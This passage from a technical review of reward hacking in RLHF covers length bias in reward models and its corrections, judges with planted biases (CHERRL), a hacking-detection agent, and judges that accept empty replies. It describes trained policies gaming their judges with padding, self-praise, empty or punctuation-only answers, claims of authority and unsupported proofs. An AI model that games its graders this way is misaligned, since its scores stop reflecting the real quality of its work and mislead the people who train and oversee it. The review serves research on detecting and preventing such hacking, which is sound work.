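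Huang and colleagues also trained policies using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers and needs no new scores during training. Calibrating the scores used to sort the answers raised the length-controlled win rate by about 7 to 9.5 points, and a simple penalty per character produced most of that gain. These results don't show what would happen in online training, where the policy can move to lengths that were rare in the reference set. The averages at those lengths would be based on few answers until someone recomputed them.

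### Learning the shape of the bias

A fixed penalty per character assumes that reward rises with length at a constant rate. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead let a small network learn the relation between length and reward. They first train an ordinary reward model and allow it to become biased. Next, the small network learns to predict the reward from the length of each answer alone. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the preference pairs again, with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models train in turns of eight steps each, so that the small network can follow the bias as it changes.

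The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or, in some cases, declined slightly. If extra length adds one point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the gain for a 100-token answer but takes three points from a 300-token answer that gained only one. The turning point may be specific to this dataset, where few answers exceeded 300 tokens.

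Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies and that 58%.

| Reward model | Correct when the longer answer was preferred | Correct when the shorter answer was preferred | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% |
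| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | about 63% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | about 63% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | about 57% |

Bias fitting brings the reward model close to the human rate. Its overall accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model, so it mostly made different mistakes rather than fewer. Zhao and colleagues argue that the accuracy it lost on pairs where the longer answer was preferred did not reflect real skill, since a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs.

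Policies trained with DPO on the new model's preferences produced responses averaging 174 tokens, down from 254, and their length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. The comparison left out post-hoc calibration, which can also fit a nonlinear relationship between length and reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether retraining the reward model is worth the extra work.

### Pairs that differ in one thing

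The three methods so far estimate the effect of length from answers that differ in many ways besides length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, edit answers to create the comparison they need. Suppose a reward model scores answer A above a shorter answer B.

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at about B's length while keeping its meaning, for example by cutting repetition and filler.
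2. The reward model compares the rewritten A with B. If B now wins, the original preference depended on length. Kim and colleagues make several such edits for each pair and count the pair as biased if more than half of the comparisons reverse.
3. For biased pairs, the new training data says that B is better than the shortened A.
4. Further pairs keep the length and change the content. The original A should beat a version of the same length with details removed or facts altered.

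By this test, 47% of nearly 50,000 pairs were biased. Some of those reversals may have been justified, because shortening an answer can remove something useful. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to reject edits that changed the meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of the shortened and lengthened versions. The judgment that B is better also came from a small model, and no person confirmed it.

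The retrained reward model stopped scoring answers by length, but it may not have learned much about quality. On pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. Its average on RewardBench was 0.51, and all the reward models in the comparison scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

The policies nevertheless differed widely. PPO training with the original reward model gave a length-controlled win rate of 19%, and training with the corrected one gave 37%, with outputs a little over half as long. A policy trained with the team's version of ODIN wrote even shorter outputs but had a win rate of only 12%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. The reward models had similar benchmark averages, so scores on fixed answers again failed to predict the result of training.

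### When the question calls for a long answer

All four corrections assume that length carries little information about quality. Huang and colleagues formally assume that the true difference in quality between answers of any two lengths averages zero. Kim and colleagues make the weaker assumption that length has no value once the content is fixed, because a longer answer with better content can still be preferred in their training data.

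The strong version is often false. In the numerical example, suppose 400-word answers about a baby's fever really are one point better on average because they list more warning signs. Then only 0.5 of the 1.5-point difference between the averages is bias. The longer answer should still lead by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but calibration subtracts the full 1.5, which puts the shorter answer ahead. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often want detail, and that some explicitly ask for it.

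Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, reply with a correction that depends on the question. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old benefits from a fuller answer, they argue, while a question about what makes garlic spicy needs only a direct one. They keep ODIN's two heads and add a third that reads only the prompt and sets a weight:

reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

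On WebGPT data, ODIN lowered a reward model's accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9%, a much larger drop than in Chen and colleagues' own test. ODIN failed on 45% of the pairs that Bu and colleagues class as length-sensitive, compared with 19% for the ordinary model. The adaptive version failed on 30% of them and reached 63.2% accuracy overall. After PPO training, GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers in 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and the ordinary policy's in 28%, and the rest were ties. ODIN's policy lost to the ordinary policy by 28% to 31%.

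The adaptive answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy, so GPT-4o wasn't simply picking the longer ones. The classification of pairs is less convincing, because Bu and colleagues separated length-sensitive from length-neutral pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, without judging what the question required. If people chose a longer answer out of habit, the method would treat their bias as a legitimate need for length.

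The policy can't change the prompt, so it can't raise the weight on the length score. But when that weight is high, the length score rewards padding as much as detail. An adaptive reward therefore limits the problem to some questions, where it relies on the quality score and the drift penalty to keep the extra length useful.

### MiniMax-M1: recalibrating during training

*MiniMax-M1* (MiniMax, 2025) gives a rare account of length bias in a large production run. M1 is an open-weight model with 456 billion parameters that reasons at length before answering. Its reinforcement learning began with mathematics, programming and other tasks that rules could check. MiniMax then gradually added 25,000 general tasks, scored by a generative reward model. For tasks with no known answer, such as creative writing, the reward model compared the policy's output with a reference answer and returned −1, 0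 or 1.

MiniMax collected several blind human preferences for each test case and used them to refine the judge's scoring criteria and prompt. To reduce bias in the judge's training data, it also checked that judgements stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. The judge still preferred long outputs to short ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

The team first tried to prevent length bias by improving the judge before training the policy. They gave it training data with a wider range of lengths and quality levels, added adversarial examples that exposed its weaknesses, and changed its architecture. These measures "frequently failed to prevent length bias during RL training", probably because the policy later wrote longer answers than those in the judge's training data.

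MiniMax therefore watched for length bias while the policy trained. Its metrics were meant to detect when outputs grew longer and earned more reward without succeeding more often or reasoning more deeply. When that happened, the team immediately recalibrated the judge. It also clipped and normalised values during training to reduce the influence of extreme scores.

MiniMax's account omits details another team would need to repeat this. MiniMax doesn't name the metrics or the level that triggered a recalibration, or explain what recalibration involved, which could have been new training data, a new prompt or a correction to the scores. It also doesn't report how many times it recalibrated, the output lengths before and after, or the result of a comparison run without recalibration. The case is good evidence that a judge can pass offline checks and still reward a policy for the wrong behavior,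 but weak evidence that recalibration fixed the problem.

Such monitoring also needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as the rate of correct answers on mathematics problems. MiniMax doesn't explain what it used for short stories, where success is hard to judge in the first place. Growth in length can also have other causes. MiniMax deliberately raised M1's output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens and found that bad outputs lengthened faster than good ones, which it attributed to the optimiser's averaging and normalisation.

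### Charging for length during training

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every extra word. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty, training made no progress on two of their three datasets. On the third, outputs shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained without a penalty. Chen and colleagues found that a penalty improved the balance between quality and length, though less than ODIN did. A penalty rate is also hard to transfer between reward models because they use different scales. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of several reward models, which helped most of them but had no effect on one and harmed another.

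GRPO makes training more sensitive to the penalty rate. The judge in the earlier example adds 0.5 points per 100 words to equally good answers. A penalty of 0.45 points per 100 words removes nine-tenths of this bias, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the remaining tenth back up, so the longest answer still gets an advantage of +1.34. With a penalty of 0.55, the same answer gets −1.34, which pushes the policy just as strongly toward short answers. Real differences in quality and random errors in the scores weaken both effects.

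A 2026 training run uses a one-sided penalty. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, trained policies on medical tasks and rubrics that language models had written. They evaluated the policies with OpenAI's length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, but during training they kept only its deduction for answers over 2,000 characters:

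reward = rubric score − 0.0147 × max(0, characters − 2,000) / 500

Under OpenAI's formula, a 1,000-character answer with a rubric score of 0.50 beats a 2,000-character answer with a score of 0.52, by 0.529 to 0.520, so a policy could gain by leaving out content that earns rubric points. Under the one-sided version, the longer answer wins by 0.52 to 0.50. But the one-sided version doesn't penalize padding until an answer reaches 2,000 characters, so any length bias in the judge goes uncorrected up to that point. Like Dr. GRPO, their training subtracts only the group's mean, so a small error in the penalty rate has only a small effect.

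Dai and colleagues don't compare runs with and without the penalty, but one of their results suggests that the penalty alone doesn't determine how long the answers are. In one pair of 9-billion-parameter runs, the full method repaired each rubric after testing it against a deliberately useless answer, and the baseline used the rubrics as written. The full method led by 7.4 points on the raw score and by 10.3 on the length-adjusted score. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the extra 2.9 points correspond to answers about 1,000 characters shorter, although part of that difference may arise because the raw score counts negative totals as zero. They gave the baselines the same training settings, so the difference in length probably came from the rubrics.

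## Biases planted in a judge on purpose

When a policy's scores rise in an ordinary training run, the log doesn't show why. Suppose that over 200 steps the answers to the parent of the feverish baby grow longer, gain headings and start to end with an offer of further help. Nobody has measured the quality of these answers, so the scores could have risen because the answers improved, because the policy exploited the judge, or both. If the policy did exploit the judge, any of the three changes could have raised the scores, because they appeared together.

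Removing one suspected bias and observing the result is inconclusive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure to others, and lists agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details among the features that reward models favour.

Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach and add a bias that they know. Their test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), has two judges. One scores each answer against its rubric, and the other only decides whether the answer contains a chosen feature:

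training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. If the feature is the phrase "feel free", an answer with a clean score of 0.6 that includes the phrase earns 1.1, more than a perfect answer without it. Training uses only the sum, but the experimenters record both parts.

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They used two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which consists of instructions with verifiable constraints. In each dataset they planted four biases, one at a time. The first rewarded particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a "feel free" closing on HealthBench. The second rewarded blessing phrases and similar warm sign-offs. The third rewarded self-praise, such as a postscript saying that the answer does what the user asked. The fourth rewarded a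 fixed three-part structure.

The clean score also comes from a language model. To check it, two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That average doesn't show whether the judge's errors tend to go in one direction. If the clean judge has its own length bias, that bias enters both the clean score and the training reward, and subtracting one from the other hides it.

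### Dating the onset

To decide when hacking begins, Wang and colleagues track the average gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers (training reward of at least 0.99) that match a simple pattern for the planted feature. They smooth both signals over five steps and find the first step where both exceed their thresholds. They do this for 12 combinations of thresholds, using three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15% to 30%). The onset is the step that most combinations give, and the earliest and latest candidates give a range.

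The gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers earn it and a gap of 0.12 means 24%. The second signal also measures how common the feature is, but with a bias, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring. Neither signal requires a fall in the clean score, so the onset is when the feature becomes common, which may be before or after quality stops improving.

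Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, where the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the trained model never adopted the blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench. The in-domain score in the table is the HealthBench result for the HealthBench runs and, for the VerInstruct runs, the result on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

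| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | In-domain score | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
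| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Every hacked policy scored 3 to 11 points lower in its own domain than the policy trained without a planted bias. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Two of the HealthBench policies still ended slightly above their starting score, but hacking removed most of the gain they would otherwise have made. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both datasets, even though the policy took longest to learn to exploit it.

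Arena-Hard would not have shown most of this. Four of the six hacked policies scored about the same as their unbiased counterparts or higher. The VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself lost nearly 10 points on IFBench but gained 2 on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the learned habits also mislead the benchmark's judge. Arena-Hard may instead be too insensitive to measure differences in a model this small, since the untrained model scored only 10.3 and training on VerInstruct without a planted bias lowered that to 8.5. On WritingBench, another general benchmark, all six hacked policies scored below their unbiased counterparts.

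### Why some biases surface early

The onsets range from step 68 to step 478, although every bias paid the same bonus. Wang and colleagues call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability, and they propose that a policy finds a bias sooner if the rewarded feature tends to occur in answers that are good anyway. They measure this with an odds ratio. The odds of a feature are the share of answers that have it divided by the share that don't, and

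odds ratio = odds among successful answers / odds among failed answers

An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. The calculation uses only the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers than in failed ones.

If 27 of 1,000 successful answers and 50 of 1,000 failed ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 27/973 = 0.028 among the successes and 50/950 = 0.053 among the failures. The odds ratio is then 0.53, the value for self-praise on VerInstruct. On this account, a policy that drifts towards self-praise loses some clean score, which slows the drift.

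The loss in score looks too small to explain the delay. If successful answers average 0.7 and failed ones 0.3, the 77 answers with self-praise average 0.44 and the rest average 0.50. An answer with self-praise then loses about 0.06 and gains 0.5, so its net gain is only an eighth smaller than it would be for a neutral feature. Yet hacking started about four times later than with the planted words.

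How often the policy produces the feature may matter more, and the odds ratio doesn't measure it. If 270 of the successful answers and 412 of the failed ones contained self-praise, the ratio would still be 0.53. But with groups of eight answers, the bonus would appear in about 96% of groups instead of 27%, so training would have far more chances to reinforce it. The two biases that appeared first, on HealthBench, both rewarded friendly closing lines, which a chat model is likely to write even without a reward.

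Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the lack of hacking in the two settings to frequency. They suggest that blessings are rare in replies to formal instructions and rigid formats are rare in medical answers, so the policy might have needed much longer to find them. *Checking the Checkers* makes a similar point about verifiers in general: a policy that can't produce the trigger can't exploit the error. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) also include frequency in the exposure score they use to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. To separate the effect of frequency from that of the odds ratio in CHERRL, an experimenter could plant a bonus for a feature that is rare but goes with good answers. Hacking should start early if the odds ratio determines its onset, and late if frequency does.

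### How much six runs can establish

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always goes with an earlier onset. With three runs per dataset, this would happen by chance in both about one time in 36. But self-praise has the lowest ratio and the latest onset on both datasets, and anything else that delays it, such as its rarity, would put it last both times. If we take self-praise's last place as given, the remaining order would match by chance one time in four.

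The ratios are also unstable. For format on VerInstruct, the ratio is 1.01 over the first 30 steps but 0.86 over the first 60. Like ODIN's correlation with length, the ratios pool answers to different prompts, so a feature will seem linked to success if it is simply more common on easy prompts.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 in addition to the original 0.5. As the bonus increased, the onset for the planted words on HealthBench moved from step 133 to 91 and then 70, and the onset for format on VerInstruct moved from step 316 to 301 and then 262. The team reports that biases with lower odds ratios took longer to surface at every bonus size. However, format has the later onset at every bonus size, even though it has the higher odds ratio in five of the six possible comparisons between the two settings (three bonus sizes, each with two windows for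 the odds ratio). These results don't support the hypothesis, but they don't refute it either, because the two settings come from different datasets, where learning may proceed at different speeds.

Exploitability, the team's other proposed property, is how fast a feature spreads after the policy finds it. In five of the six hacked runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The format feature on VerInstruct spread more slowly. To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. It succeeded every time with the planted words, 99% of the time with blessing phrases and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. They conclude that a policy's ability to produce a feature limits how fast it can exploit the bias.

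This is plausible, but the only evidence is one run in which the format spread slowly. The model can produce the format two times out of three, so it is hardly incapable of it. The format may instead have spread slowly because many VerInstruct prompts impose constraints that a three-part structure would break.

In the runs with different bonuses, the format's share reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169 and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312, so more than tripling the bonus made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that ability determines how fast the format spreads. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could also contribute, because it can cancel the size of a bias. The format may also have spread for some reason unrelated to the bonus, which could be checked by looking at its share in the run without a planted bias. With such similar shares, the earlier onset at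 the largest bonus may be partly an artefact. If the gap thresholds stayed the same, a bonus of 1.0 would reach them when half as many answers earned it.

The bonus did affect the use of the planted words. They reached a 20% share at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest. The rise from 20% to 60% took 29 steps with the smallest bonus, 18 with the middle one and 20 with the largest.

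### Finding the onset in a training log

Developers who train against an ordinary judge have no clean score to compare with. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent, RHDA (Reward Hacking Detection Agent), that works from the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores in a training log. It compares answers from early and late in the run, forms a hypothesis about what has changed and counts how often the suspected feature occurs at steps in between. It then narrows the search to the steps where the count starts to rise sharply.

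The better of two versions of RHDA, which ran on Qwen3.5-plus, missed the reference onset by an average of 20 steps over the six hacked runs. Most of the error came from the format run, where the change was gradual and the agent's estimate of step 383 was still within the range. In the other five runs, the average miss was under 8 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by an average of 33 steps with the same model and 46 with Claude Opus. A simpler monitor, which read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm on any of the HealthBench runs. Showing it the scores as well didn't help. RHDA cost about five cents per run.

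All six runs in this test contained hacking, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. An agent that always suspects hacking could do well here and still be useless to a developer whose run has none. The two settings where no hacking appeared would be an obvious place to start measuring false alarms. The planted features also leave traces that are easy to count, such as a repeated phrase, whereas a policy that learned to sound confident about doubtful claims would be harder to catch.

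RHDA was better at finding when the problem began than what caused it. On HealthBench, it dated the planted words to within five steps but called the problem length inflation, even though the evidence it cited was the "feel free" closing. The other version of the agent called the blessing phrases verbosity inflation. The agents may have defaulted to a familiar diagnosis, or noticed that an extra closing line makes an answer longer. The answers may also have been growing because the clean judge favoured length, which CHERRL's reward gap can't detect.

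### Where length would fall

Wang and colleagues did not plant a length bias, so its place in their scheme has to be inferred. The odds-ratio account would predict a very early onset, because longer answers to rubric-scored questions tend to succeed more often. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same clinical cases, and both models' scores rose with length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present. If 60% of successful answers and 40% of failed ones were over some length, the odds ratio would be 1.5/0.67 = 2.25, about twice the highest value in CHERRL. Length should also be highly exploitable, since any language model can write longer answers.

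Length and success are less closely linked when the answers come from different models. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both score about 38 on HealthBench Hard before adjustment for length. The adjusted scores imply that Opus 5's answers averaged about 2,800 characters and Sol's about 1,700. Training, however, compares only answers from the same policy.

An early onset for length would not show that the odds ratio is the right explanation, because long answers are also common from the start, and an explanation based on frequency would predict the same early onset. CHERRL's definition of onset would also need to change. In the training run that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes, HealthBench answers averaged 2,067 characters at the start. If every answer over 2,000 characters received a bonus, perhaps half would earn it before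 any training. The reward gap would start at about 0.25, twice the highest threshold, so hacking would count as beginning at the first step. An experimenter would have to measure the increase from the starting level and look for the point where longer answers stop earning higher clean scores.

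## Judges that accept empty answers, and which flaw a policy exploits first

Unlike the biases that Wang and colleagues planted in CHERRL, the flaws in ordinary judges are unintended. Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they noticed this when a training run collapsed. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was learning to answer questions, and the judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, compared each reply with a reference answer and returned yes or no. During training the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, 94% of the trained policy's replies were the same short phrase, which introduced reasoning that never followed. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's replies as correct.

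This judge's task was easier than scoring medical advice or a story, because the judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare the response with it.

### Replies with no content

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies on five sets of questions, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general reasoning. Four of the replies were blank or only punctuation, and six were words or phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. None of them answers any question, so a judge's false-positive rate is the share of questions on which it accepts such a reply. The last column of the table shows how closely each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

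| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
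| Same, with the repair | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two-thirds of the empty replies. The agreement test could not detect this because it used a model's real attempts to solve the problem. Acceptance rates also vary widely by subject, which matters because a policy needs only one empty reply that the judge accepts on its training questions. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on one general dataset and 28% on olympiad problems.

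Larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty answers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model hardly agreed with people. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the reply. When the question was removed from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero, which supports this explanation for mathematics, but its rate on general reasoning questions fell only from 62% to 50%. Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%.

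To repair the flaw, the team took an existing set of 160,000 marked answers and had GPT-4o-mini write worked solutions to 20,000 of the questions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled it as a wrong answer. None of the ten test replies appeared among these sentences, so the near-zero rates show that the training also worked on replies the judge had not seen.

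Most of the improvement, however, came from ordinary training on the original 160,000 examples, which alone cut Qwen2.5-7B's average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The repair removed most of the rest and lowered the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Testing on a fixed list of ten replies also doesn't measure how the repaired judge would fare against a policy that keeps trying new ones.

Newer models can still accept empty answers. Lyu and colleagues audited two Qwen models released in 2026, with their thinking traces switched off. One accepted a single punctuation mark as the correct answer on 84.7% of 471 maths problems. The other accepted each of the 14 replies they tried on at most 1.5% of the problems.

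### A more accurate judge that did worse in training

A list of the replies a judge accepts doesn't predict how a policy will use them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO. A rule-based checker marked each answer, and a small judge model rechecked those it rejected. They compared a general 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge with a version they had fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning raised precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall (the share of right answers accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

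After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. This did not happen when the original model was the judge, although it also accepted many empty replies in direct tests. A third judge, which gave its verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted almost no empty replies, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

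### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues explain the difference by how often the policy actually produces a reply that the judge wrongly accepts. They call this the exposure of a pattern, meaning a kind of empty or deceptive reply:

exposure = share of the policy's answers that show the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

The expected number of times a pattern earns a reward in a training step is the share of answers that contain it, times the rate at which the judge accepts those answers, times the number of answers in the step. In these experiments, each step had 256 answers, eight for each of 32 prompts. In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers claimed to be correct on special authority, and the judge accepted 61% of them. Another 0.59% asserted that a proof existed without giving it, and the judge accepted 90% of those.

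- Claims of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewarded answers per step
- Unsupported proofs: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 rewarded answers per step

The judge was more easily fooled by the unsupported proofs, but the policy exploited the claims of authority first, at step 60.

### The experiment

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues made the patterns more common in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that almost never writes empty replies on its own. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers, with some answers replaced by one of 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once. This varied how often the policy produced a pattern while keeping the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern fixed.

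The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four core judges each trained all three starting policies on both a hard and an easy problem set, for 24 runs. Three other judges trained them on the hard set only, for nine more. The last three runs were controls without seeded patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of outputs that showed it, were wrong and still passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

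Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 seeded runs.

| Score recorded before training | Picked the first exploited pattern | AUROC, core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Predicting that less accurate judges would be exploited more gave an AUROC below 0.5.

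The false-positive rate has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure because many of the comparisons are easy. One of the four core judges accepted almost nothing, so any sensible score ranks its patterns low. Predicting which pattern a policy exploits first within a run is harder, and exposure did this much better than the false-positive rate. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

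The AUROC below 0.5 for accuracy seems to come from differences between the hard and easy problem sets, and is poor evidence that accurate judges are easier to exploit. Accuracy takes one value for each judge and problem set, so it can't distinguish patterns within a run. If each judge instead gets a single overall accuracy, the AUROC is about 0.54. Across 12 pairs of judge and policy, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that judges better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less deeply by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation between accuracy and when hacking began was too uncertain to show whether it was positive or negative.

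Exposure also explains the puzzling result in Huang and colleagues' runs. Lyu and colleagues used the same two judges and held the starting policies fixed. The fine-tuned judge accepted a single symbol as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard runs but the original in only one, even though the fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers.

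Seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which weakens those runs as a test. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one pattern first, while either frequency or the false-positive rate predicted the other. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern that exposure predicted.

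### Why only hard prompts

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On the easy ones, it had solved five to seven. The explanation starts with GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If a judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has the advantage

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

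Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one, which means that an empty reply that passes gains a larger advantage when most honest attempts fail.

A pattern also earns a negative advantage each time the judge rejects it. On average it gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. Apart from a constant factor close to 1, the average advantage is

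(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an average advantage of about +1.0 on the hard problems and −0.06 on the easy ones, so the policy would do slightly better on easy problems by trying to solve them. This explains why there was no exploitation at all on the easy problems better than the size of the advantage alone does. Multiplying the policy's rate of producing a pattern by this average advantage gave an AUROC of 0.993, slightly above that of exposure.

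Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would shrink the gap between hard and easy problems, but a pattern would still be reinforced only when it scores above its group's average. The two problem sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. On open-ended tasks, the similar risk would come from prompts where honest answers score badly. A vague but polite reply to the parent of the feverish baby can't outscore serious answers that get a 7, but it might outscore them if they all get a 2.

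The group average also explains why exposure predicts only the first exploit. As the first exploited pattern becomes more common in the groups, the average acceptance rate rises towards that pattern's own rate. A pattern that the judge accepts even more often can then replace it, provided the policy still produces that pattern. This happened in three of the four two-pattern runs in which the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate.

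Blocking a flaw did not stop exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to reject one pattern in each, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of them. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited a different one, only 10 and 20 steps later than before, respectively.

### Seeded patterns and natural ones

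Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03 per step, and no pattern with an exposure under 1.92 spread in the main runs. Accordingly, the three control runs, which had no seeding, showed no exploitation.

The experiment therefore provides good evidence about which of several available flaws a policy will exploit first, but little about how a flaw becomes available. It covers one small policy, 300 training steps, maths problems with whole-number answers and patterns that researchers already knew. The 33 seeded runs also start from only three policies. A larger policy might find a flaw that nobody has listed, and nobody could calculate its exposure beforehand.

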